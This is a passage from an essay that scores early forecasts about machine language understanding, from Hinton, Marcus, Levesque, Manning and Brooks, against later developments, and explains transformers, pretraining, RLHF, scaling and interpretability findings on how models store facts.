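His 2015 statements are easier to check. He told Beyer that a really smart system, "surely, it, too, will have attention", and that prediction held. He was much less sure about learning from unlabelled data, which he called "mysterious". He said he could not articulate what people wanted from it, and that it did not yet make a profound difference in any important application. He still expected an explosion of new applications once researchers understood it better, and was convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses".

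In ordinary text, each word is the correct answer to what comes after the words before it. A program can therefore treat unlabelled text as an enormous set of labelled examples, and Sutskever's recipe for labelled data applies almost unchanged. *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, a commentary on another interview in the newsletter Interconnects, praises how much he got right that year. The praise is fair for large networks and simple learning methods, but in that interview he was talking about supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers.

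### Hinton's deadlines

Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, was more willing to give a timeframe. In a Reddit Q&A in November 2014, excerpted in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), he said he would be disappointed if, in five years' time, nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". He gave no probability, but he set a fairly clear deadline of November 2019.

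A much more limited version arrived early, in 2015, when Subhashini Venugopalan and colleagues, including Mooney, trained a network on short YouTube clips to describe each in a sentence. By 2019, some systems could produce several sentences about a longer video, but they made many mistakes and were far from able to retell its story. Models that could follow a long film and answer questions about the plot came in 2024. Hinton was right about the method and partly right about the date, since a one-sentence caption counts as a very short story.

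He also predicted that "in a few years time" a chip in someone's ear would translate like the Babel fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Google announced translation earbuds in 2017, but the translation ran on a phone and Google's servers. His timeframe is too vague to judge as right or wrong.

Hinton made the boldest forecast in an interview with the *Guardian* in May 2015. According to Android Authority (2015), he thought that Google was close to algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation, and that researchers could give machines a human-like "common sense" within a decade by encoding thoughts as vectors.

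By May 2025, machines could clearly hold a natural conversation, but whether they had common sense was less clear. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a description of everyday events, GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023 and people about 95.6%. But in 2024 GPT-4 also took the pen that held John's toy box to be a writing pen, and models still made mistakes that people rarely make. The forecast was therefore partly right. It was still much better than any of Lenat's, and most people in 2015 would have thought it too optimistic.

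The prediction of "thought vectors" was also partly right. Language models represent meaning as vectors, but they use many for each passage instead of one for each thought.

On Reddit, Hinton preferred to test machines with questions about pictures rather than text, because programs that shuffle symbols without understanding them "can often fool us". If common sense requires something beneath the behaviour, the same doubt could apply to today's chatbots, and his common-sense forecast remains open.

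### Manning's reply

By 2015, some people in machine learning expected their methods to overwhelm the study of language. Manning, then president of the main professional association for computational linguistics, quoted a panellist who compared the field to a rabbit in the headlights, but advised against panic.

He discusses two doubts raised by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who had said in September 2014 that he would spend a billion dollars on language if he had it. Jordan found deep learning's results on language less convincing than its results on vision. He was also much less convinced that the way forward was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures".

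Manning agreed with the first doubt. Deep learning had cut Google's voicemail transcription errors by 49% but had not brought a similar improvement to higher-level language tasks, and he wrote that it "could easily turn out that this remains the case". Most of the gains in language tasks so far had come from word vectors. His description was accurate in 2015. His forecast is too hedged to score, though dramatic gains did arrive within a few years.

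Manning was less persuaded by the second doubt, and he was right, since "huge amounts of data and a black-box architecture" fairly describes GPT and its successors. He also saw why the counting approach was a dead end. He called the growing sparsity of longer word sequences "conceptually bankrupt", because vectors let a program use a large context without having seen the exact phrase.

Manning himself claimed that the problems of language would not go away, and that people who knew about language would design the systems. He pointed to projects such as a common scheme for labelling grammar across languages, and hoped that more people would study how a sentence's meaning is built from its parts. The problems remained interesting, but linguists did not design the systems that handle them, and models learned to combine the meanings of words without anyone specifying how.

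### Who named the method

The table scores what each forecaster said about the method separately from any deadline.

| Forecaster | Claim | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, 2006 | Learning to predict text will beat hand-coding | Held | None |
| Mahoney, 2006 | Far more text would make models worse | Failed | None |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | Use unlabelled text and simple models that memorise it | Held in part | None |
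| Church, 2011 | Rules and theory return in the 2010s | Failed | Failed |
| Mooney, 2014 | One vector cannot hold a sentence's meaning | Held in part | None |
| Jordan, 2014 | Big data and black boxes are probably not the way | Failed | None |
| Sutskever, 2014 | A big network and a big dataset guarantee success | Cannot be scored | None |
| Sutskever, 2015 | A really smart system will have attention | Held | None |
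| Hinton, 2014 | Deep learning can tell the story of a video by 2019 | Held | Held in part |
| Hinton, 2015 | Thought vectors bring common sense by 2025 | Held in part | Held in part |

Mahoney came closest to naming what later worked. He picked the training task, predicting the next piece of ordinary text, and explained how a program that did it well could answer questions. He did not say what kind of program could do this, and the contest he supported rewarded small ones. Sutskever named the kind of program, but in August 2015 he still had not named the task. Halevy and his colleagues favoured data in general, and their advice on models would have led a reader away from neural networks.

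## Predictions that learning alone would fail at common sense, 2011 to 2018

Sutskever and Hinton expected bigger networks to bring machines steadily closer to understanding language. Other researchers thought such networks would keep failing on simple sentences, because understanding those sentences takes everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made up of such sentences.

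### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Readers see at once that "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included one about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit. The permit is refused because "they" feared violence in one version and because "they" advocated violence in the other.

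In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the rules. The two sentences may differ by only a word or two, and both must be so easy that readers don't notice the ambiguity. A program must also be unable to find the answer by matching words. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks this rule, because pills can't be pregnant. So does a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Levesque and his colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

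The pairing guards against other shortcuts. A program that always picks the first thing mentioned will be right when the word is "big" and wrong when it is "small". The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that relies only on clues other than the changed word does no better than chance.

Levesque and his colleagues therefore expected word statistics to fail. In another schema, Joan thanks Susan for all the help she had "given" or "received". The two words appear in similar contexts, but swapping them changes whether "she" is Joan or Susan. They thought that a large collection of text "would likely not help much", and that it was "wildly implausible" that statistics could settle the example about the councilmen. They expected success to come from explicit common-sense knowledge like Cyc's, but were willing to accept statistics if it worked better.

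They said a program that passed would very probably be behaving in a way that, in people, we would say shows thinking. They left the question of whether it was really thinking to philosophers.

A language model can take the test without any rules about containers. It compares the probability of "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" with the probability of the same sentence ending in "because the suitcase is too big", and picks the more probable version. On Mahoney's view, a good enough model should get this right, because information about how containers work makes text easier to predict. Mahoney and Levesque had opposite expectations about the same kind of test, so the result helps show which of them was right.

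### From guessing to 90%

The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems. The organisers had collected these as a qualifying round because true schemas were so hard to write. The best program got 58% right, or about 35 problems. If every problem had two possible answers, a program that guessed would do at least that well about one time in eight, and the best of six guessing programs would do so more than half the time.

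The winner used a neural network. Most of the other entries relied on hand-written knowledge, but their developers had included only the knowledge needed for the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. The contest gave at least as much reason to doubt Levesque's preferred approach as to doubt learning.

The later scores come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), except for the 57.1%, which comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

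| Date | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 58% |
| 2018 | First system to beat chance on the standard 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Language model, on 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Language model, on a related set | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | Language model, on the 273 sentences | 90.1% |
| | People | about 95% |

The prediction that text statistics would not get past the schemas had failed by the end of 2019.

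Part of the improvement came from asking the question differently. In the related set, a program originally had to decide whether "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from the sentence about the councilmen. In 2018, systems built on BERT, a language model from Google, did no better on this version than a program that always gave the most common answer. Models did much better once researchers turned the examples back into a choice between two meanings of a pronoun. So the models could use what they had learned only when the question was put in a certain way, which is a weakness, but a very different one from not having learned it.

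Some researchers had predicted this result. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving understanding. That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the schemas. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

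Hofstadter's prediction held in part. He expected engineers to find tricks for one very narrow kind of problem, and the makers of the successful models did train some of them further on pronoun problems. But those models had learned from general text and could do many other language tasks, so Kocijan and colleagues seem too generous when they say that Hofstadter turned out to be correct.

### Was the test too easy?

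Kocijan's co-authors include Gary Marcus, as well as Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge. The group accepts that models have largely defeated it, but calls this "a weak and unconvincing proof of commonsense reasoning ability".

They first point to flaws in the sentences. Other researchers found that word association alone is enough to answer 37 of the 273. For example, if a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs repairs, "it" is probably the roof, because people often talk about repairing roofs. However, these 37 can't explain the scores. A model that scored 90.1% answered 246 correctly. Even if that included all 37 easy ones, it got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

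A more serious problem is that models may have seen the sentences, or discussions of them, in their training text. One group changed the scoring, the training and the form of the task to correct for this and other weaknesses, and existing models then scored significantly lower. The group studied only models with extra training on labelled examples.

The challenge also covered very little of common sense. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, and many promising ideas failed because English has complicated rules about pronouns. Only one schema in the collection deals with what people know about one another's beliefs. Programs did not have to explain their answers either. In 2013, researchers had suggested requiring explanations, but the organisers saw no clear way to grade them. Models that chose the right answer often proved unable to pick the right explanation from a list.

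The last objection is that a model might apply facts about how containers work when it interprets a pronoun, but not when it plans how to pack a box. This was reasonable in 2022, but by 2026 Claude could apply the same facts to a problem that didn't involve a pronoun, working out that John's toy box was not inside a writing pen.

In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote that using what we know was "the only explanation that makes sense" of people's ability to answer the schemas. Kocijan and colleagues later conceded that it was a mistake to assume that a program needs common sense to work out what pronouns refer to. Either the models that passed had picked up some of this knowledge from text, or the schemas never required it. Critics who raised the second possibility in 2011 deserve more credit than Davis and Morgenstern, who adopted it only after the models had passed.

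### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made a more general case against relying on learning. In *The New Yorker* in November 2012, he wrote that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He argued that it had no way to represent causes and no obvious way to make logical inferences, and that it would probably have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling". In an excerpt posted by pbokelly (2012), *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, Marcus held up Watson as the better model because it used such techniques as one element among many.

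Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, develops the argument at length. Its steps are roughly these.

1. A neural network learns to match inputs to outputs, such as pictures to labels, by adjusting its connections to fit a set of examples.
2. It handles new cases well if they fall between the examples, but not if they fall outside their range.
3. Language is always taking people outside that range. Many sentences are new, and understanding them often requires facts that they don't mention.
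4. People cope because they can apply an abstract rule to anything. Tell them that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21, and they can say immediately whether they have one.
5. Programs that manipulate symbols can do this too, because a rule about *x* works whatever *x* is.
6. Deep learning therefore needs to work together with symbol manipulation if machines are to reach general intelligence.

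The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Marcus supported with experiments from 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, written in binary, from input to output, using only even numbers for training. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. When the input was 15, for example, the output was 14.

In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the network had been trained only on examples with 0 as the last digit and had learned always to output 0 there. The examples fit "always end in 0" just as well as "copy the last digit", but people would guess the second rule, which the networks never learned.

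Marcus also gave evidence from language. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 networks that answered questions by finding the right words in a passage. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the passage, such as one about a made-up quarterback, cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%. The networks had evidently learned to look for words that resembled the question.

All this was accurate about the networks of the time. The mistake was to assume that language would stay outside the range of the training examples. Marcus considered whether more varied examples could widen that range, but thought they were more useful for images than for language. Developers then trained models on so much text that far fewer sentences fell outside the range.

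### What became of the ten limits

The 2018 article lists ten limits of deep learning. For language, they stood roughly as follows in December 2026.

| Limit | Position |
|---|---|
| Needs enormous amounts of data | Persists in training, but a trained model can learn a new word from one definition |
| Learns shallow patterns that transfer poorly | Largely overcome, since one model can do many tasks |
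| Has no natural way to handle clauses within clauses | Overcome in practice |
| Struggles with inferences that go beyond the text | Largely overcome |
| Is hard to see into | Persists |
| Does not combine well with prior knowledge | Largely overcome, since models learn facts from text and can use others in the prompt |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | No agreed test |
| Assumes a stable world | Persists in part, because training stops at some date |
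| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Persists |
| Is hard to engineer with | Persists in part |

Marcus attached the words "thus far" to nine of the ten limits, so strictly those nine are descriptions of the field in 2018, not predictions. It would be wrong to score them as failed or successful forecasts according to whether researchers have since overcome them.

Two of Marcus's other claims did fail. He wrote that problems of common sense lay essentially outside the scope of deep learning, and that it had "little to offer" them. His examples were whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily. Marcus added that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to apply deep learning to these problems, which should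 have made him less confident.

Marcus also underestimated learning from unlabelled data. He discussed programs that learn by predicting the next frame of a video, much as language models learn from text. He thought the approach was useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". He was wrong about inference but mostly right about the other two, since researchers still find it hard to trace why a model gave a particular answer.

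Several of Marcus's best-known statements did not include a way to test them. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", but did not say what would count as hitting one, or how to recognise the "human-level cognitive flexibility" that would require other tools. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, an interview with the website Edge, he said researchers were "nowhere near" a system that could summarise an article in a way that people could trust. Models now summarise articles well, but their summaries sometimes include made-up details, so whether they meet his standard depends on how reliable the reader needs them to be.

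Hinton had doubts too. Marcus quotes an August 2017 interview in which Hinton was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each connection in a network. The news site Axios reported Hinton's view that entirely new methods would probably be necessary. He worried that networks depended on labelled examples. Pretraining on ordinary text largely removed that problem, but today's models still learn by back-propagation.

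Marcus has kept to his conclusion and restated it in the title of a later essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. As a co-author of the Winograd paper, he also argued that success on a narrow test is little evidence of common sense. Another reply is that models which use tools such as calculators are really hybrids. Whether that reply holds depends on where the models' language ability came from.

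### Two debates about built-in structure

On 5 October 2017, Marcus debated Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. In its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness compared their disagreement to the nature-nurture debate in psychology.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the question as a formula:

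cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate has no *r* or *k* and hardly any *a*. Marcus proposed ten things to build in, most of them kinds of representation. According to Marcus, LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate.

Marcus's best example was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any person. Its makers had described a close predecessor as starting from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that they had given these programs the rules of the game, a representation of the board and a method for searching possible moves. He was right that this was a hybrid of learning and built-in structure. But the example is weak evidence about whether people should build in knowledge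 of language, because language, unlike chess, has no short list of exact rules that a programmer can write down.

LeCun also debated Christopher Manning, at Stanford on 2 February 2018. Manning, who had told computational linguists in 2015 not to panic about deep learning, argued that networks needed more linguistic structure. The moderator, See (2018), reports that Manning called structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil".

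Manning reasoned that the right structure lets a program learn more from less data. Sentences contain phrases within phrases, so he thought networks for language should be built the same way. He admitted that such networks had produced mixed results. He also complained that huge datasets had "perverted the field" by rewarding simple, inefficient programs that did little more than look up the most similar example.

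LeCun replied that any assumption people build in will be wrong for some of the data. He argued that programs would find the structure for themselves once they could learn well without labels. He wanted them to learn by constantly predicting "everything from everything".

LeCun was much closer to being right about language. Within a year, researchers had trained GPT and BERT to predict missing or upcoming words in ordinary text, without building in any grammar. Manning's claim that imposed structure was the key to learning without labels failed. His point about efficiency has held up better, since language models still need far more text than a child hears. The models were not blank slates, though, because people designed their attention mechanism.

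LeCun also suggested that convolutional networks, an image-recognition design he had helped to invent, might be obsolete in ten years, that is, by February 2028.

By the end of 2018, LeCun and Marcus disagreed less than their arguments on Twitter implied. The Next Web (2018) quotes LeCun as saying it was "quite obvious" that something was missing, and that deep learning "will be part of the solution". In December, Marcus wrote in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) that AI would need both deep learning and symbols. These statements could both be true, so later events could not show which man was right unless someone first specified what was missing.

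### An exam and two research programmes

In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics set itself a much clearer test in 2011, when it began the Todai Robot project to see whether a program could get into the University of Tokyo, or Todai. According to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), the team aimed for a high score on the national exam for university applicants by 2016 and a pass on the university's own exam in 2021.

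In November 2016, the team stopped trying to get its program into the university. The team's director, Noriko Arai, told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was not good at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The program had scored 525 out of 950, or 55%, on a mock national exam that month. DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016) reports that the university required at least 80%.

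The program could not grasp the meaning of many questions, but it still did better than most applicants. Its standard score was 57.1, on a scale where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. If the scores followed a bell curve, it beat about 76% of applicants. Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017) gives a similar figure from a talk by Arai, who said the result "alarmed" her.

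The project missed its original goal. Arai's decision to stop looks sensible, because language models were still poor at such exams in 2021. But in 2025, the Japanese company LifePrompt gave that year's University of Tokyo exam to OpenAI's model o1 and reported that its answers would have earned admission. The project's guess of ten years was a few years short, but much more accurate than most of Lenat's.

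In February 2018, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen announced $125 million over three years for the Allen Institute for AI, partly for a common-sense project called Alexandria. Etzioni, who had argued for machine reading in 2006, ran the institute. In October, the US military's research agency DARPA announced a programme called Machine Common Sense. It aimed to build programs that learn about objects and people from experience, as babies do, and a separate program that learns common sense by reading the web.

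Both funders believed that AI lacked common sense and would not gain it without special effort. Neither gave a date or named an ability that existing methods would never reach, so neither made a prediction that can be scored. DARPA also backed more than one approach, and one of them, reading the web, is a form of learning from text.

Some of the results undermined the expectation that had motivated the funding. Researchers at the Allen Institute, led by Yejin Choi, thought the Winograd schemas had become too easy and paid online workers to write a harder collection, WinoGrande, with about 44,000 problems. A language model with extra training on WinoGrande then scored the 90.1% on the original schemas. In 2019, the institute's program Aristo, which also relied on language models, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam.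 Marcus had recommended such a challenge in 2018 to push AI beyond what it could learn from large sets of labelled examples.

### Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of predictions with dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. He used "by" with a year for things he expected to have happened by then, and "no earlier than" with a year for things he thought others expected too soon. The predictions below are the most relevant to deep learning and language.

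| Prediction | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Held |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" appears beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Held in part |
| A conversational agent keeps track of long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, deployed 2025 | Held in part |
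| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot has any real idea of its own existence, or understands people's as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

In January 2019, *MIT Technology Review* suggested that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end. The era continued, but Brooks's first prediction still came true, because he had predicted only that such stories would appear.

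Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts large language models, which became famous in 2023, as the next big thing he had predicted. He had also predicted that the winning idea would already be published, and the main paper behind these models was. Asked whether he saw them coming, he answers "No and yes". He did not know what the idea would be, and even at the start of 2023 he thought it might be a mixture of neural networks and symbols.

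This marking is disputable because language models are deep learning. If "beyond deep learning" means a different method, nothing has qualified yet, and Brooks's prediction runs until the end of 2027. Either way, he was right that nothing would qualify before 2023.

He is stricter with himself about conversation. He accepts that ChatGPT doesn't fall into recognisable patterns, but says he was "too optimistic" because it has no lasting memory beyond the text in front of it. But by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is at least a limited form of long-term context. He also gave 2025 for deployment in the original entry without specifying whether he meant "by" or "no earlier than". If he meant the latter, he could not have been too optimistic.

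In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged seven more of his predictions before their dates had passed and counted 19 still open. The two about robotics were both dated "no earlier than 2028", and he settled them early because he saw no real progress. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so a cautious forecaster can be right often by choosing distant dates. Brooks deserves some credit, since many people in 2018 expected robots and driverless cars much sooner, but these predictions are weaker evidence that he understood what learning could do with language.

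Brooks's prediction about a six-year-old's understanding is hard to judge because he set no test for "any real idea". A robot running a language model can already talk fluently about its own existence and other people's. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists of using words well could argue that the prediction has already failed, but Brooks could reply that he did not mean talk.

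## What produced language ability after 2018

The idea that Brooks was waiting for in January 2018 had been published in June 2017. "Attention Is All You Need", by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, describes a neural network called the transformer, which they designed for translation. Other researchers then trained transformers to predict ordinary text, and by 2020 a large one could attempt almost any language task that a user described to it.

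### Predicting the next word

Pretraining means training a model on large amounts of general text before adapting it to particular tasks.

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector.
2. In each layer of the network, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of its own, then transforms each vector separately.
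3. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. The program looks at the token that really comes next. The penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is the number of bits a compressor would need for it.
5. Back-propagation works out how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training can change, so that the real token becomes slightly more likely. Then the program moves on to more text.

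If the model gives "pen" a probability of 1% after "The box was in the", the penalty is 6.6 bits. If training raises the probability to 2%, the penalty falls to 5.6 bits.

Earlier translation networks also used attention, but they processed a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues removed that restriction, so a computer could process all the words of a passage in parallel during training. This made much larger models practical.

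The transformer also uses attention within a single text. To update the vector for "pen", it computes a score s for "pen" itself and for each earlier word, then turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

If "pen", "box" and "toy" score 2, 1 and 0, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The vector for "pen" then takes in information from the three words in those proportions, so unlike a word2vec vector, it differs between a story about toys and a story about ink. The network learns how to score the words, so nobody has to write rules about which ones matter.

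### GPT, BERT and scale

OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018. Sutskever, who had called learning from unlabelled data "mysterious" three years earlier, was one of its four authors. The model learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 books. The researchers then trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task, such as pairs of sentences marked by whether one implies the other. It beat the best previous results on nine of 12 tasks.

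Google's BERT followed in October. Its developers picked 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. This training suits tasks like classifying a sentence, but it is awkward for writing one, since the words on the right have not been written yet.

Both models still had to be trained on labelled examples for every new task. OpenAI tried to avoid this extra training with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The user describes the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered 4.1% of a set of questions people had typed into Google. GPT-3, with 175 billion, correctly answered 29.9% when its prompt included example questions and answers.

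By then, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that, given enough text and computing power, a model's average penalty was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is its number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the penalty by about 16%, and the growth from GPT's 117 million to GPT-3's 175 billion should have cut it by about 43%. This claim is much better than Sutskever's 2014 guarantee of success, because a larger model could have proved it wrong. But it predicts only the penalty, not which abilities will appear.

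More text helped too, contrary to Mahoney's expectation. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed a model four times its size that was trained on much less text.

### Ratings and checkable answers

GPT-3 often continued a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI changed this in three stages. People first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a second network learned to give each response a score r such that

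P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Raters should prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. In the third stage, reinforcement learning trained the model to produce higher-scoring responses. Raters preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method.

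Developers were again relying on human labour, but in a different form from Cyc's. A few tens of thousands of prompts can't contain much of a model's knowledge of the world, so nearly all of that knowledge must have come from pretraining. People were mostly training the model on which of its abilities to use.

People can give a high rating to a wrong answer that sounds right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained partly on such tasks, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail. DeepSeek's model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, four successes in 16 attempts give an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each success then counts for (1 − 0.25)/0.43,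 or about 1.7, and each failure for about −0.6. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect.

During this training, one version's accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began writing much longer reasoning and rechecking its own steps, although nobody had given it examples of this.

### How a network holds facts

NELL and Google's Knowledge Graph stored each fact as a separate entry. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested how well a language model could supply facts without such entries. Their test, LAMA, turns facts into sentences with a missing word, like "Dante was born in ___", and checks whether the model's top prediction is correct.

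On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, BERT got 32.3% right. A program that extracted triples from sentences known to contain the facts got 33.8% when it was given credit for any triple with the right relation, even if the names were wrong, and 6.1% without this allowance.

The comparison slightly overstates BERT's ability, because always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations. The scoring was strict enough that BERT lost a point for giving an Australian politician's party as "Labour" instead of "Labor".

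In 2019, BERT could supply many facts but had a poor grasp of the sentences that stated them. Petroni and colleagues warned that it might simply have learned which names occur together, and further tests supported their concern. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes a version of their test with "not" added to each sentence, in which BERT often filled the gap in "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", also caused errors. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that accuracy dropped steeply with such changes.

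Researchers have since learned more about where language models store facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes how attention combines the words "Michael" and "Jordan", and how an MLP then adds facts about him, such as that he plays basketball.

An MLP can hold many facts in the same set of numbers. In the simplest memory of this kind, each fact links a key vector k (France) to a value vector v (Paris), and the memory adds all the links together:

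M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying M by a key looks up its value. Suppose every key has length 1, and the keys for France and Italy overlap by 0.1. Looking up France then gives Paris plus 0.1 times Rome. Paris is still the closest match, so the answer is right. As the memory stores more facts, these small errors add up, and eventually some answers are wrong. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that an MLP is equivalent to a memory like this once its inputs are suitably transformed. It also showed that the number of facts an MLP can hold grows with its number of parameters P as P / log P, the best rate any method could achieve.

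Fact retrieval in real models is messier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied how two models complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the information in some layers with information about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Retrieving most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts could also be retrieved by at least one other route. They concluded that the storage of knowledge in these models is "far from being well understood".

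Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, are more optimistic. They agree that a fact usually involves many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent related ideas. For example, one neuron adds "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that short descriptions can capture what individual neurons do.

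Models can combine facts as well as recall them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found internal features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Lenat's 2017 question about the President's height required combining facts in the same way. But the model also had a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

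Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks, towards work that can help with safety sooner. Nobody can yet reliably find and fix any given factual error in a large language model the way Cyc's staff could with a wrong assertion.

### Easy questions, 16 times in a row

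By late 2026, the best models rarely failed at ordinary language tasks, so researchers had begun to measure how consistently they succeeded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models could not search the web or run code. The questions came in groups of four near-copies, and the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four attempts each.

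The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on all 16. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered a question correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). But most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time.

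Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. On groups of questions with no pictures, the top nine models got all 16 tries right between 83% and 97% of the time. In the reasoning and language category, three models tied for the best score at 88.9%, or 16 of only 18 groups.

The way questions were selected favored people over models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they dropped any group of questions if fewer than three of four human raters could answer the first one. Even so, individual raters got only 90.8% of the remaining first questions right. Across all the candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Marcus had written in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to make logical inferences.

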